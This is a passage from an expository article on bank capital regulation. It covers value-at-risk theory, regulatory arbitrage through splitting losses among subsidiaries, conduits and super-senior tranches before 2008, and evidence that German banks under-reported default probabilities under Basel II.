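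### The case for value-at-risk

Regulators set capital tests mainly to protect a company's lenders. On this view, a test should depend only on how much the company might fail to repay, not on how much its owners gain in good years. He and Peng (2018), in *Surplus-Invariant, Law-Invariant, and Conic Acceptance Sets*, take this as their first condition. Their second is that the test should depend only on the probability distribution of the company's results, so that supervisors can check it against data. Their third is that multiplying all of a company's positions by the same number should not change whether it passes. They prove that, apart from some technical variations, only value-at-risk tests meet all three conditions.

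Expected shortfall fails the first condition. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of ending the year with assets $10 short of its debts, and otherwise ends it with a $10 surplus. The worst 2.5% of cases consist of the 1% with a shortfall and another 1.5% with a surplus. The company's expected shortfall is (1 × 10 − 1.5 × 10) / 2.5 = −$2, so it passes. If the surplus were only $1, its expected shortfall would be (1 × 10 − 1.5 × 1) / 2.5 = $3.40 and it would fail, although its lenders face the same losses in both cases. The result of an expected shortfall test can also depend on the currency of the company's accounts. The result of a value-at-risk test depends only on whether the company is likely enough to repay, so it is the same in dollars and in euros.

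The theorem also explains why value-at-risk ignores the size of a shortfall. If scaling a position up or down never changes whether it passes, a shortfall of $1 must count the same as a shortfall of $1 billion. If the owners' gains do not count either, the test can depend only on how likely a shortfall is. A regulator who cares about the size of a shortfall therefore has to drop one of these conditions, for example by capping the average amount that lenders lose. That test still ignores the owners' gains, but a company that only just passed would fail if it doubled in size. This may be reasonable, since its failure would then cost lenders twice as much.

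### What an investor does under the limit

A bank can end up with large uninsured losses under a value-at-risk limit without trying to game it. In *Value-at-risk-based risk management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out what an ordinary risk-averse investor would do under such a limit. The investor can trade freely in a market that sells protection against any outcome, and must keep the chance of ending below some floor to a set level, say 1%.

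To see how the investor chooses, suppose that someone starts with $100 and must end the year with at least $90 in all but 1% of outcomes. Without the limit, this investor would end below $90 in the worst 5%. The table divides that 5% into slices of 1% each. A dollar that arrives in a crash costs more today than one that arrives in a calm market, because other investors want it too. (The figures assume logarithmic utility, a standard way of describing aversion to risk, and an interest rate of zero.)

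| Outcomes, in slices of 1% | Wealth without the limit | Price today of $1 in that slice | Cost of raising wealth to $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | $50 | 2.00 cents | $0.80 |
| Second worst | $65 | 1.54 cents | $0.38 |
| Third worst | $75 | 1.33 cents | $0.20 |
| Fourth worst | $82 | 1.22 cents | $0.10 |
| Fifth worst | $88 | 1.14 cents | $0.02 |

The limit allows the investor to leave one slice uninsured. Insuring the worst slice would cost 80 cents, more than the other four put together, because the gap to fill is widest there and each dollar of insurance costs the most. So the investor insures only the other four slices, the moderate losses, for 70 cents. That money reduces wealth in the uninsured outcomes, including the worst one. Wealth there falls from $50 to $49.63, so the limit has made the largest loss slightly larger.

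Basak and Shapiro prove that an investor under the limit always leaves the worst outcomes uninsured, and that the total probability of these outcomes is exactly what the limit allows, whatever the investor's wealth or taste for risk. They also find that investors under the limit often hold more risky assets than investors without one, and so lose more when they lose. When enough investors follow such limits, share prices become more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. Basak and Shapiro suggest limiting the expected size of losses instead.

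Danielsson's 2002 article describes a more deliberate version, in which a bank trades options to hit a value-at-risk target. A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike. Suppose a bank holds shares worth $100 that have a 1% chance of falling below $80, so its value-at-risk is $20, and it wants to report $10. It buys a put with a strike of $90 and, to help pay for it, sells five much cheaper puts with a strike of $80. Ignoring premiums, if the shares end anywhere between $80 and $90, the bank's position is worth $90, so its value-at-risk is $10. Below $80, the bank must pay out on the five puts it sold. If the shares fall to $60, it loses $110, compared with $40 without the options.

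Basak and Shapiro's investor faces a limit on wealth at one future date, but under the 1996 rules a bank recalculates its value-at-risk every day. As the shares in the example approach $80, the chance of a large loss rises above 1% and the reported figure jumps, so the bank must sell, buy protection or find more capital. Daily recalculation therefore limits how long a bank can keep such a position in a slowly falling market, but it doesn't help if the price drops from $100 to $60 overnight.

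### Dividing a loss among companies

A bank can also lower the sum of its companies' values-at-risk by dividing the events that cause a loss among them. Suppose a company has a 4% chance of losing $100, so its value-at-risk at 99% is $100. The owners set up five companies, divide the 4% into five separate events of 0.8% each, and write contracts under which each company bears the whole $100 loss in its own event and nothing otherwise. Each company now has less than a 1% chance of losing money, so its value-at-risk is zero. The owners still have a 4% chance of losing $100 overall.

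A simple bound limits how far this can go. Each company's loss exceeds its 99% value-at-risk at most 1% of the time. With two companies, at least one exceeds its figure at most 2% of the time, and otherwise the combined loss is no more than the sum of the two figures. That sum is therefore at least the 98% value-at-risk of the combined loss. With five companies, the sum is at least the 95% value-at-risk of the combined loss, which is zero in the example.

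Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, prove that a group can always reach this bound and show how. The first company takes the group's entire loss in the worst 1% of outcomes, the second takes the entire loss in the next worst 1%, and so on. The last company takes whatever remains. Suppose a group would lose $1,000 in the worst 1% of outcomes, then $400, $200, $100 and $50 in the next four slices of 1%, and nothing otherwise:

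| Number of companies | Smallest possible sum of 99% figures | Equivalent value-at-risk of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 99% |
| 2 | $200 | 98% |
| 3 | $100 | 97% |
| 4 | $50 | 96% |
| 5 | $0 | 95% |

With three companies, the first bears the $1,000 loss, the second bears the $400 loss, and each has a value-at-risk of zero. The third bears the rest and has a value-at-risk of $100.

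Cautious people share a risk in the opposite way. Karl Borch showed in 1962 that risk-averse partners do best when each bears part of any loss. According to *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023), sharing losses like this is never best for three or more parties who each care only about their own value-at-risk. They do better if one of them bears the whole loss and the others bear none.

The bound holds only while the companies' allowances add up to less than 100%. Beyond that, the total requirement can fall without limit. For example, 125 companies could each have their own event of probability 0.8%, with exactly one of the events certain to happen. They agree that the company whose event happens will pay $1 to each of the other 124. Every company gains $1 with probability 99.2% and loses $124 with probability 0.8%, so each has a value-at-risk of minus $1. The payments cancel out and the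 group as a whole has taken no risk, but its total requirement has fallen by $125. With payments of $1 million each, the requirement falls by $125 million.

Wang (2016), in *Theory and Practice of Risk Measurement*, defines the regulatory arbitrage of a risk measure as the difference between the requirement on a whole position and the smallest total requirement that can be reached by dividing it up. For value-at-risk, the difference is infinite for every position. A measure is convex if its figure for a weighted average of two positions is never higher than the same weighted average of their separate figures. For any convex measure that depends only on the distribution of results, the difference is finite, and it is zero if the measure is also coherent. Righi and Moresco (2020), in *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures*, extend Wang's approach to pieces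 assessed by different measures. They mention business lines and different dates of sale as examples, so the pieces need not be companies.

A group that agreed to unlimited payments would soon have subsidiaries with debts they could not pay, so the infinite result has little bearing on practice. Weber (2017), in *Solvency II, or How to Sweep the Downside Risk Under the Carpet*, proves a version in which the payments stay within fixed limits. Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurance companies, requires each insurer to hold enough capital to meet its obligations over the next year with a probability of 99.5%. Even with these limits on payments, a group with enough subsidiaries can reduce its total capital requirement to what it would be if the best possible outcome were certain.

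At a 99.5% confidence level, the group needs 200 subsidiaries, because the test allows each one a 0.5% probability of failing. Suppose the group's assets will exceed its debts by $300 million in the best case and fall $100 million short of them in the worst. The group gives each subsidiary an equal share of the best case, $1.5 million. It also assigns each one a different set of outcomes, with a total probability of 0.5%, in which that subsidiary must cover the whole difference between the group's result and the best case. In the worst case, one subsidiary must cover $400 million with its $1.5 million and fails, while the other 199 keep their shares. Every subsidiary passes the test, but the sets together include every possible outcome, so one subsidiary fails in any year in which the group does more than $1.5 million worse than its best case.

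Weber shows that the construction works for any measure that leaves out a fixed share of the worst outcomes, however it treats the rest. This includes measures more refined than value-at-risk, such as range value-at-risk, which leaves out the worst outcomes and averages the losses in the band below them. Expected shortfall includes all of the worst outcomes, so his theorem does not apply to it.

### Assumptions, and what consolidation prevents

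Weber assumes that supervisors test each company separately and add up the requirements, that the companies can write any transfer contracts, and that nobody calculates a requirement for the group as a whole. The third assumption matters most, because if a supervisor adds up the companies' results before applying the test, the contracts between them cancel. The five companies in the earlier example then count as a single group that loses $100 with probability 4%, and its value-at-risk is $100 again.

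Solvency II essentially requires such a calculation for insurance groups, as Weber acknowledges, and the Basel rules have applied to banks on a consolidated basis since 1988, so the trick does not work for companies that supervisors already treat as one group. Weber worries that value-at-risk gives owners a reason to arrange their companies so that supervisors do not treat them as a group. The value-at-risk of a whole group can be higher than the sum of the separate figures, in which case owners gain by keeping the companies apart, for instance through a network with several owners and some members outside Europe. Owners want supervisors to consolidate under a coherent measure, because the group figure is then never higher than the sum.

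The companies may not need a common owner. Embrechts and colleagues study a market in which each firm tries only to lower its own capital requirement, and firms can pay one another to take on losses. No firm may take on more than the total loss. If the chance of any loss is no greater than the firms' combined allowances (1% each under a 99% limit), the firms end up dividing the loss as a single owner would. Fifty such firms could share a loss that has a 40% chance of happening, and each would report a value-at-risk of zero. Because they have no common owner, there is no group to consolidate. In a version where firms also care about their average losses, the price of passing on a loss is just its average size, with nothing added for the capital that someone ought to hold against it. The model leaves out much that restrains real firms, including the chance that a partner cannot pay, and Embrechts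 and colleagues call it simplistic to suppose that regulatory capital is a firm's only concern.

Even with a perfect group calculation, a group may hold enough capital in total while the subsidiary that owes the money has none. Because each subsidiary has limited liability, the owners could move its assets elsewhere through contracts within the group, let it fail and keep the rest of the group. Weber concludes that regulators should combine group calculations with joint liability, which makes every company in a group liable for the debts of the others.

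The contracts may be the largest practical obstacle. In Weber's construction they are bets on the group's own future balance sheet, which managers can influence, and he leaves the task of rebuilding them from traded assets to later research. The companies also have to know the probabilities well. A company that takes a slice of exactly 1% has a value-at-risk of zero, but if the true probability is 1.1%, its value-at-risk jumps to the full loss. Embrechts and colleagues prove that the best division is always fragile in this way if any of the parties uses value-at-risk. Owners could allow for error by choosing slices of 0.8%, as in the five-company example, but they would need a few more companies.

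Weber claims only that sophisticated firms might be able to hide their risk this way. He recommends that regulators use coherent or convex measures. A coherent measure removes the gain from splitting a loss, while a convex one that is not coherent only limits it. *Intragroup transfers, intragroup diversification and their risk assessment* (2015) reaches a similar result for groups whose companies work in different currencies, where transfers may release unlimited capital under value-at-risk but not under convex measures. Expected shortfall is coherent, so it would stop owners from gaining by splitting a loss, though *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* argues that it still fails to restrain traders who seek extreme risks.

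## 2004 to 2009: assets with low risk weights and the financial crisis

In the years before 2008, banks built up real positions that behaved like the bet that earns $1 and occasionally costs $99, whereas Weber's groups of 200 subsidiaries were hypothetical. The banks' positions paid a small, steady income and needed very little capital, but they could lose a great deal in a severe slump.

### Risk weights based on credit ratings

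In a securitisation, the company that buys the loans usually sells several classes of bonds, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses on the pool, and each higher one loses money only after those below it have lost everything. Credit rating agencies grade the tranches, with AAA the best grade. Basel II, the Basel Committee's 2004 accord, used these grades to set each tranche's risk weight, while for ordinary loans it let large banks use their own estimates of default. The table applies Basel II's standard weights to a pool of $100 of company loans, with illustrative tranche sizes.

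| Tranche | Size | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA and AA | $80 | 20% | $1.28 |
| A | $6 | 50% | $0.24 |
| BBB | $5 | 100% | $0.40 |
| BB | $3 | 350% | $0.84 |
| Unrated | $6 | Capital equal to the full amount | $6.00 |
| All tranches | $100 | | $8.76 |

The charges on all the tranches add up to slightly more than the $8 charge on the loans, so a bank saves capital only if it holds the senior tranches and someone else holds the junior ones. A bank that sells $100 of company loans and buys $100 of AAA tranches backed by similar loans cuts its required capital from $8 to $1.60. Or it can keep the $8 of capital and hold $500 of the AAA tranches.

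Some reduction was justified, because the top tranche is safer than the loans in an ordinary recession. If the pools lose 10%, a bank with $100 of loans loses $10 and a bank with $500 of top tranches loses nothing. But the top tranche bears all losses beyond 20% of the pool. If the pools lose more than about 24%, the bank with the tranches loses more than the bank with the loans. With a 30% loss, the first loses $62.50 and the second loses $30.

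US regulators had made a similar change in November 2001, with weights nearly identical to those Basel II later adopted (Miller 2017, *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis*). The weight on an AAA tranche of a privately issued mortgage security fell from at least 50% to 20%. An AAA corporate bond still carried 100% in the United States, so it needed five times as much capital as the tranche. The tranche also usually paid more interest. Investors had a reason to ask for more, since a top tranche loses money only in a deep slump, when most other investments are losing too. A rating reflects how likely a loss is, but not whether it would come at the same time as the bank's other losses.

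### Commercial-paper vehicles

Buying top-rated tranches was position choice. Banks could reduce the capital charge further through placement, by putting assets in a separate company called a conduit. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) examines all the conduits that the rating agency Moody's covered between 2001 and 2009. A typical conduit bought loans and AAA securities with three to five years left to run. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, to money market funds. Most of the paper fell due within 30 days, and the conduit repaid it by selling more. The bank promised to buy the paper at full value if other investors stopped buying.

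The capital charge depended on how the bank worded this promise. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay whatever happened to the assets, so it needed as much capital as if it owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, it had to pay only if the assets were not in default. US regulators regarded this as help with a temporary cash shortage. They required no capital for it at first, and from 2004 they required a tenth of the normal charge, or 80 cents on $100 of company loans.

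But the contracts usually defined default as a downgrade to a low credit rating or a rise in late payments above a set level. Ratings and late payments change slowly, and the paper fell due within weeks, so investors could collect their money before the assets counted as being in default, leaving the bank with the losses.

This business nearly ended after the energy company Enron, which had used similar companies to hide its debts, collapsed in 2001. US accounting rule-makers decided that banks should show conduits on their balance sheets, and the market stopped growing while banks waited to see whether their capital requirements would rise. In July 2004 US bank regulators ruled that banks could permanently leave the conduits' assets out of their risk-weighted assets.

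US banks also had to meet a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which ignores risk weights. To keep conduits' assets out of this total, they sold outside investors a note that absorbed the conduit's expected loss. According to one industry estimate, these notes came to only about 0.1% of the conduit's assets, and any larger loss stayed with the bank.

The amount of such commercial paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had issued $93 billion, slightly more than the bank's $91 billion of Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had guaranteed $12.5 billion of the paper with only $1.3 billion of Tier 1 capital.

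On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held US mortgage securities, saying it could no longer value them. Money market funds stopped renewing asset-backed commercial paper, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion. Sachsen Landesbank could not honour its guarantees and needed a rescue within eight days. Investors with a credit or liquidity guarantee got all their money back, and few of the others lost anything. Acharya and colleagues found that only 2.5% of the paper had defaulted by the end of 2008.

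### Capital relief from AIG

Some European banks kept their loans and bought insurance on them from AIG, an American insurance group. The contracts were credit default swaps, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller covers losses if borrowers default. AIG covered only the super-senior part of a pool of loans, which would not lose money until the parts below it, including some rated AAA, had lost everything.

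AIG owned a French bank, Banque AIG, which acted as the seller in many of these contracts. Under the 1988 Accord, a loan guaranteed by a bank in a rich country received that bank's 20% risk weight. The insurance therefore cut required capital on $100 of company loans from $8 to $1.60, even though it covered only unlikely losses and left the likely ones with the buyer.

In its annual report for 2007, AIG reported $527 billion in super-senior swaps, of which about $379 billion reduced the capital requirements of banks, mainly in Europe. AIG expected most of these banks to cancel their swaps once they had moved to Basel II. This is good evidence that they had bought the swaps to lower their capital requirements, since the new rules would change their capital charge but not the risk of their loans.

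The capital-relief swaps did not cause AIG's collapse. Most of its losses came from about $78 billion of other swaps, on pools made up largely of mortgage securities. As the pools fell in value, the buyers demanded collateral that AIG could not supply, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. If AIG had failed, the European banks would have lost their insurance and had to hold the full 8% capital again in the middle of the crisis.

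### Super-senior tranches at UBS

UBS, the largest Swiss bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on securities linked to US mortgages. In April 2008 it published a report to its shareholders explaining the causes. Its supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, confirmed UBS's findings in its own investigation, summarised in *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

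About half of the loss, $21.7 billion, came from super-senior tranches of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securitisations of other securities, here mostly mortgage-backed ones. UBS created CDOs and sold the lower tranches to investors. The super-senior tranches paid so little interest that they were hard to sell, so UBS kept them in its trading book. It could borrow cheaply because of its high credit rating, and it lent to all its trading desks at the same low rate. The profit on each dollar was tiny, so the CDO desk needed a very large position to earn much. By the summer of 2007 it held about $50 billion of these tranches.

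The bank's risk measures captured almost none of this. UBS relied on the tranches' AAA rating to measure their risk, and AAA securities had historically been steady in price. On part of the position, it bought protection against the first 2 to 4% of losses and treated these tranches as fully hedged. UBS regarded the tranches as neutral for value-at-risk, so they did not appear in its main internal risk reports. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of what they could hold. The capital requirement was also small, because it depended on value-at-risk and the rating.

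A 4% hedge is enough only if losses never go much beyond 4%. Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB tranches from different mortgage pools, each of which absorbs its pool's losses between 5% and 8%. The CDO loses nothing if every pool loses 5%, but if every pool loses 8%, all 100 tranches are worthless, and so is the CDO's super-senior tranche. Diversification doesn't help when house prices fall across the whole country. Neither the rating agencies nor UBS had allowed for this sensitivity.

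The CDO desk also believed it could sell all $50 billion at short notice if it had to. Capital requirements for the trading book reflected a similar assumption, because they measured losses over ten trading days.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for the sake of bonuses, or that risk controllers had ignored dangers they had recognised. UBS kept adding super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, and the managers responsible considered asking for higher limits. The board had set ambitious growth targets for the investment bank but kept a conservative appetite for risk. A large position with almost no measured risk was compatible with both, so it could grow without anyone planning to deceive the supervisor. In early 2008 UBS took its US mortgage positions out of its value-at-risk calculation. *5,500 jobs to go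 at UBS as losses continue* reported that the bank now called value-at-risk an inadequate measure of such illiquid positions and an unsuitable tool for controlling them.

### How the losses compared with capital

The table compares losses with the capital required at the reduced charges and at a full 8%. The conduit figures cover all conduits with liquidity guarantees and apply the US charge of 80 cents per $100, although many European banks held no capital against theirs. The UBS figures use the 20% weight on AAA tranches outside the trading book, because the bank did not publish the charge on these positions alone.

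| | Size | Loss | Capital at the reduced charge | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduits with liquidity guarantees | $844bn | $42bn to $127bn | $6.8bn | $67.5bn |
| UBS's super-senior tranches | $50bn | $21.7bn | $0.8bn | $4bn |

The conduit losses are an estimate, because Acharya and colleagues had no data on actual losses and assumed that the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value. State Street, one of the few banks to publish a figure, reported a loss that works out at about 23% before tax.

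Even at the full 8%, UBS's capital on the tranches would have covered less than a fifth of its loss. But a full charge might have deterred banks from buying the assets. Acharya and colleagues estimate that conduits earned banks about 0.1% of assets a year, while capital at 8% would have cost about 0.4%, so the business would have lost money. At a tenth of the charge, capital would have cost 0.04% and the business would have made a profit. This estimate assumes that shareholders want an extra 5% a year on their money however much capital the bank has. If Admati and colleagues are right that shareholders would accept less from a bank with more capital, the true cost was lower.

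Citigroup wrote down $18 billion in the last quarter of 2007 alone. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, cite a report that all but $1 billion of this came directly or indirectly from highly rated tranches. They estimate that at the end of 2006 Citigroup held up to $201 billion of these tranches, or 10.7% of its assets, including assets in its conduits. Its common equity was 6.3% of assets, so a 60% fall in the value of the tranches would have wiped it out. In 2009 the Basel Committee raised the trading-book charges on securitisations.

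### Why some banks held so much more than others

Most banks held hardly any of these securities. Erel and colleagues estimated from regulatory filings that the median of 231 US banking groups had 0.15% of its assets in highly rated tranches at the end of 2006. The fourteen groups with large trading books averaged nearly 5%, or 6.6% including conduits. JPMorgan held about 4% including conduits, well under half of Citigroup's share. All of these banks could use the same low risk weights, so the weights alone cannot explain the differences.

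The best predictor of a bank's holdings of highly rated tranches was whether it securitised loans itself. Banks that did held 1.5 percentage points more of their assets in these tranches than similar banks that did not. Among the largest banks, holdings did not rise with size, though they should have if banks expecting a government rescue had bought the most. Holdings were also unrelated to the structure of the chief executive's pay. Banks that had increased their borrowing most when the 2001 rule came in, a rough sign that they were inclined towards regulatory arbitrage, did not hold significantly more.

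A bank that creates tranches may keep some to reassure other investors, or because it hasn't yet found buyers. It may also have started securitising to save capital. *Why Did U.S. Banks Invest in Highly-Rated Securitization Tranches?* (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2011), an earlier version of the study, favoured the explanation that banks wanted to reassure investors, but the final version concludes that the data cannot separate the motives. Miller found that large securitising banks increased their holdings after the 2001 rule, while smaller banks barely changed theirs. This timing fits a response to lower capital charges, but the securitisation market was also growing fast for other reasons.

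Wrong ratings help to explain why the losses were so large. They also help to explain the purchases, because banks that trusted the ratings thought they were buying safe assets. The behaviour of UBS's managers in 2007 fits this, as does the finding by Erel and colleagues that banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth in the bank's shares did not hold fewer tranches. But bankers who are sure that an asset is safe can still game the rules, because they will see capital held against it as a waste and look for ways to avoid it.

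Banks could have been searching for yield and gaming the capital rules at the same time. AAA tranches paid more than other AAA bonds, which is a reason to buy them under any capital rule. But super-senior tranches paid very little, so they were worth holding only for a bank that could borrow cheaply and needed almost no capital for them.

The choice of guarantee is better evidence of gaming, because liquidity and credit guarantees gave investors nearly the same protection and differed mainly in their capital charge. A bank that was only seeking yield or trusting the ratings would have had little reason to prefer one to the other, yet commercial banks mostly used liquidity guarantees. Acharya and colleagues found that the banks with the least equity relative to total assets sponsored the most paper with liquidity guarantees, but they found no such relation for credit guarantees. In Spain and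 Portugal, where regulators required the same capital for a conduit's assets as for a bank's own, banks sponsored no conduits.

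## 2007 to 2022: risk weights built on banks' own default estimates

Banks had used conduits and super-senior tranches to cut required capital by changing which assets they held and where they held them. Basel II also let large banks cut it on ordinary loans through their choice of model. From 2007 a bank with its supervisor's approval could estimate how likely each borrower was to default and put that estimate into a Basel Committee formula that set the required capital. Riskier loans now needed more capital, which removed banks' old reason to prefer weak companies to strong ones, but banks supplied the most important number in the calculation themselves.

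### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The Committee called this the internal ratings-based approach. It describes each loan with four numbers:

- the probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year;
- the loss given default (LGD), the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower does default, after it has sold any collateral;
- the exposure at default (EAD), the amount the borrower owes at that point;
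- the maturity (M), the remaining life of the loan in years.

In the Basel Committee's text of the accord, a bank on the foundation version of the approach estimates only PD and takes the other values from the rules, which usually means an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years for an unsecured company loan. A bank on the advanced version estimates all four. For a loan to a large company, the capital needed per euro lent is

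K = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b),

with R = 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD) and b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and G is the inverse of N. The risk weight is K multiplied by 12.5, which is one divided by 8%.

The formula comes from a model in which a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. The value of those assets depends partly on the state of the economy, which all companies share, and partly on factors specific to the company. R, the asset correlation, sets how much the economy matters. It runs from 24% for the safest companies down to 12% for the riskiest. G(PD) is the point below which the company defaults, and G(0.999), which is about 3.09, represents an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The N term is therefore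 the expected default rate among such companies in a year that bad.

The formula then subtracts PD, the average default rate. The Basel Committee's *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that banks should cover average losses from interest income and provisions, and need capital only for losses above the average. So the requirement is a one-year value-at-risk at 99.9%, less the expected loss. The last factor equals 1 for a one-year loan and raises the charge for longer loans.

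The Committee also wanted the capital required for a loan not to depend on the bank's other loans, since supervisors could hardly check a separate portfolio model for every bank. That works only if each bank has a very large number of small loans. The formula adds no extra charge when a bank lends heavily to one industry, so its supervisor has to deal with the concentration separately.

Here is the calculation for a 2.5-year loan of €100 million with an LGD of 45%, at two estimates of PD:

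| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Asset correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss rate in that year | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Loss rate after subtracting the average loss | 5.86% | 4.17% |
| Maturity factor | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Required capital | €7.39m | €5.57m |

The risk weights match those in the Committee's table, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019). A bank that reports a default probability of 0.5% instead of 1% needs about €1.8 million less capital for this loan.

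The saving is largest for safe borrowers, because the risk weight rises steeply at low PDs and then flattens. Cutting the estimate from 2% to 1.5% saves about €0.7 million, while cutting it from 0.5% to 0.03% saves €4.4 million. Basel II set the lowest PD a bank could use for a company at 0.03%. The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, raise this floor to 0.05%. Capital is also proportional to LGD, so an advanced bank that reports an LGD of 30% instead of 45% cuts the requirement by a third.

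A bank estimates PD by sorting its borrowers into grades and working out how often companies in each grade default. The grading relies mainly on a company's accounts, but a model may also use judgements about the quality of its managers or its competitive position, and a loan officer can override the result. The Committee required at least five years of data and anticipated some of the ways banks might game the rules. A bank had to agree a plan with its supervisor for moving its loans to the new approach, and the plan was not to be "motivated by a desire" to minimise its capital charge. Once a bank had adopted the approach, it could return to the standard one only in extraordinary circumstances.

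### German loans under two sets of rules

Germany's switch to Basel II let researchers compare default estimates that affected capital with estimates that did not. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022) used the German central bank's register of loans of €1.5 million or more. Only 45 of 1,603 banks adopted the internal ratings-based approach, but they included the largest banks and made about half of the loans.

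These 45 banks moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, taking up to five years, because the supervisor first had to approve the models for each portfolio. Meanwhile, each bank reported PDs for all its company loans. The PD set the capital requirement for approved portfolios. Portfolios still awaiting approval were under the standard approach, where the PD did not affect capital and unsecured company loans had a fixed weight of 100%. The table shows averages for 2008 to 2012, counting each loan once a year.

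| | Loans under the standard approach | Loans under the bank's own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 59,000 | 237,985 |
| Average reported PD | 2.62% | 1.76% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.17% | 2.59% |
| Average risk weight, using the formula for both | 59.0% | 49.0% |
| Recorded losses | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

On loans where banks' own default estimates determined capital requirements, banks reported less risk but had more defaults. The average estimated probability of default for these loans was about 0.8 percentage points below the actual default rate.

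The sample covers a recession, when one would expect estimates built on past data to be too low. For the loans under the banks' own estimates, the gap between defaults and PDs shrank as the economy recovered, from 1.5 percentage points in 2008 to 0.3 in 2010. But the PDs on the other loans, which came from the same banks in the same recession, were about right in 2008 and too high afterwards. The difference between the two groups stayed between 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points every year.

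The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower. To rule this out, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, when one bank's loan was under the new approach and the other's was not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year. That chance was the same for both, because German loan contracts generally treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them. The bank whose capital depended on its estimate reported a PD 22 to 29% lower than the other bank's. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting this gap would raise required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%.

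The banks' estimates were furthest from actual defaults where a low estimate saved the most capital. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the new approach into four equal groups by reported probability of default (PD). The capital columns show the requirement per €100 of unsecured lending.

| Group, by reported PD | Actual defaults divided by reported PD | Capital at the reported PD | Capital at the actual default rate |
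|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| Second quarter | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Replacing the reported default probabilities with actual default rates would have raised required capital on the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The lowest quarter accounts for €24.4 billion of that.

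Sorting loans this way exaggerates the pattern somewhat. Even if every bank made honest errors in both directions, the group with the lowest reported PDs would contain many loans whose estimates were too low by accident. Default rates in a recession also overstate long-run risk. The €34.7 billion therefore probably overestimates what banks gained by gaming. But Behn and colleagues repeated the test after sorting companies by the average PD that all their lenders had first reported, which depends less on any one bank's error, and again found more under-reporting for safer companies. They also found that banks with lower capital ratios reported lower PDs for the same company in the same year.

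### Whether the lenders knew

The low estimates came mainly from new lending. When a portfolio moved to the new approach, the PDs on existing loans did not change noticeably. A supervisor could easily have spotted a general cut. But PDs were further below actual default rates for loans made in the twelve months after the reform than for loans made in the twelve months before it. The gap was wider by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans under the standard approach showed no such difference.

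The models were good at ranking borrowers. Approved models separated future defaulters from other companies slightly better than models still awaiting approval, since supervisors approved the best ones first. But the models' default estimates were too low. This could happen if loan officers left unfavourable judgements about a company out of the inputs. A model approved on old data would then underestimate defaults even though nobody had altered it.

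There is also an innocent explanation. Suppose five banks make unbiased estimates of a company's PD, and the one with the lowest estimate offers the best terms and gets the business. Only that bank's estimate enters the loan register, so recorded PDs will be too low even though the banks' estimates were right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it could explain why the bias was concentrated in new loans. The effect would be stronger under the new approach, because a low estimate also reduced the bank's cost of making the loan.

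Behn and colleagues used interest rates to test whether banks believed their own default estimates. If a bank believed that a company was safer than other lenders thought, it should have been willing to charge less. But companies paid higher rates on loans under the new approach, even when the study compared two loans to the same company in the same year. This suggests that the lenders saw risk they did not report.

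This is the best evidence of intent in the study, but it is indirect. The register does not record interest rates, so the researchers worked them out from repayments and each company's total interest bill, which they could do for only 11,759 of nearly 300,000 observations. A company has the same chance of default whichever bank lends to it, so a higher rate on one of its two loans must reflect something else. It could be a bank's more pessimistic private view of the company, or a weaker claim on its assets, which the collateral data captured only in part.

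Loans under the advanced approach, which gave banks more freedom, had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the foundation approach. This is evidence against another explanation, that rigid rules stopped banks from updating their models, because banks with more freedom should then have done better. The sample was too small to confirm the pattern in the comparison of loans to the same company. Behn and colleagues conclude that banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and do not accuse them of fraud. They add that an accidental bias would have weakened the banks just as much.

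The 45 banks also expanded their lending by about 9% relative to the others after the reform, especially to companies with low PDs. The Committee had meant to steer banks towards safer borrowers, but the banks understated the risk of these borrowers most.

### Several banks rating the same loan

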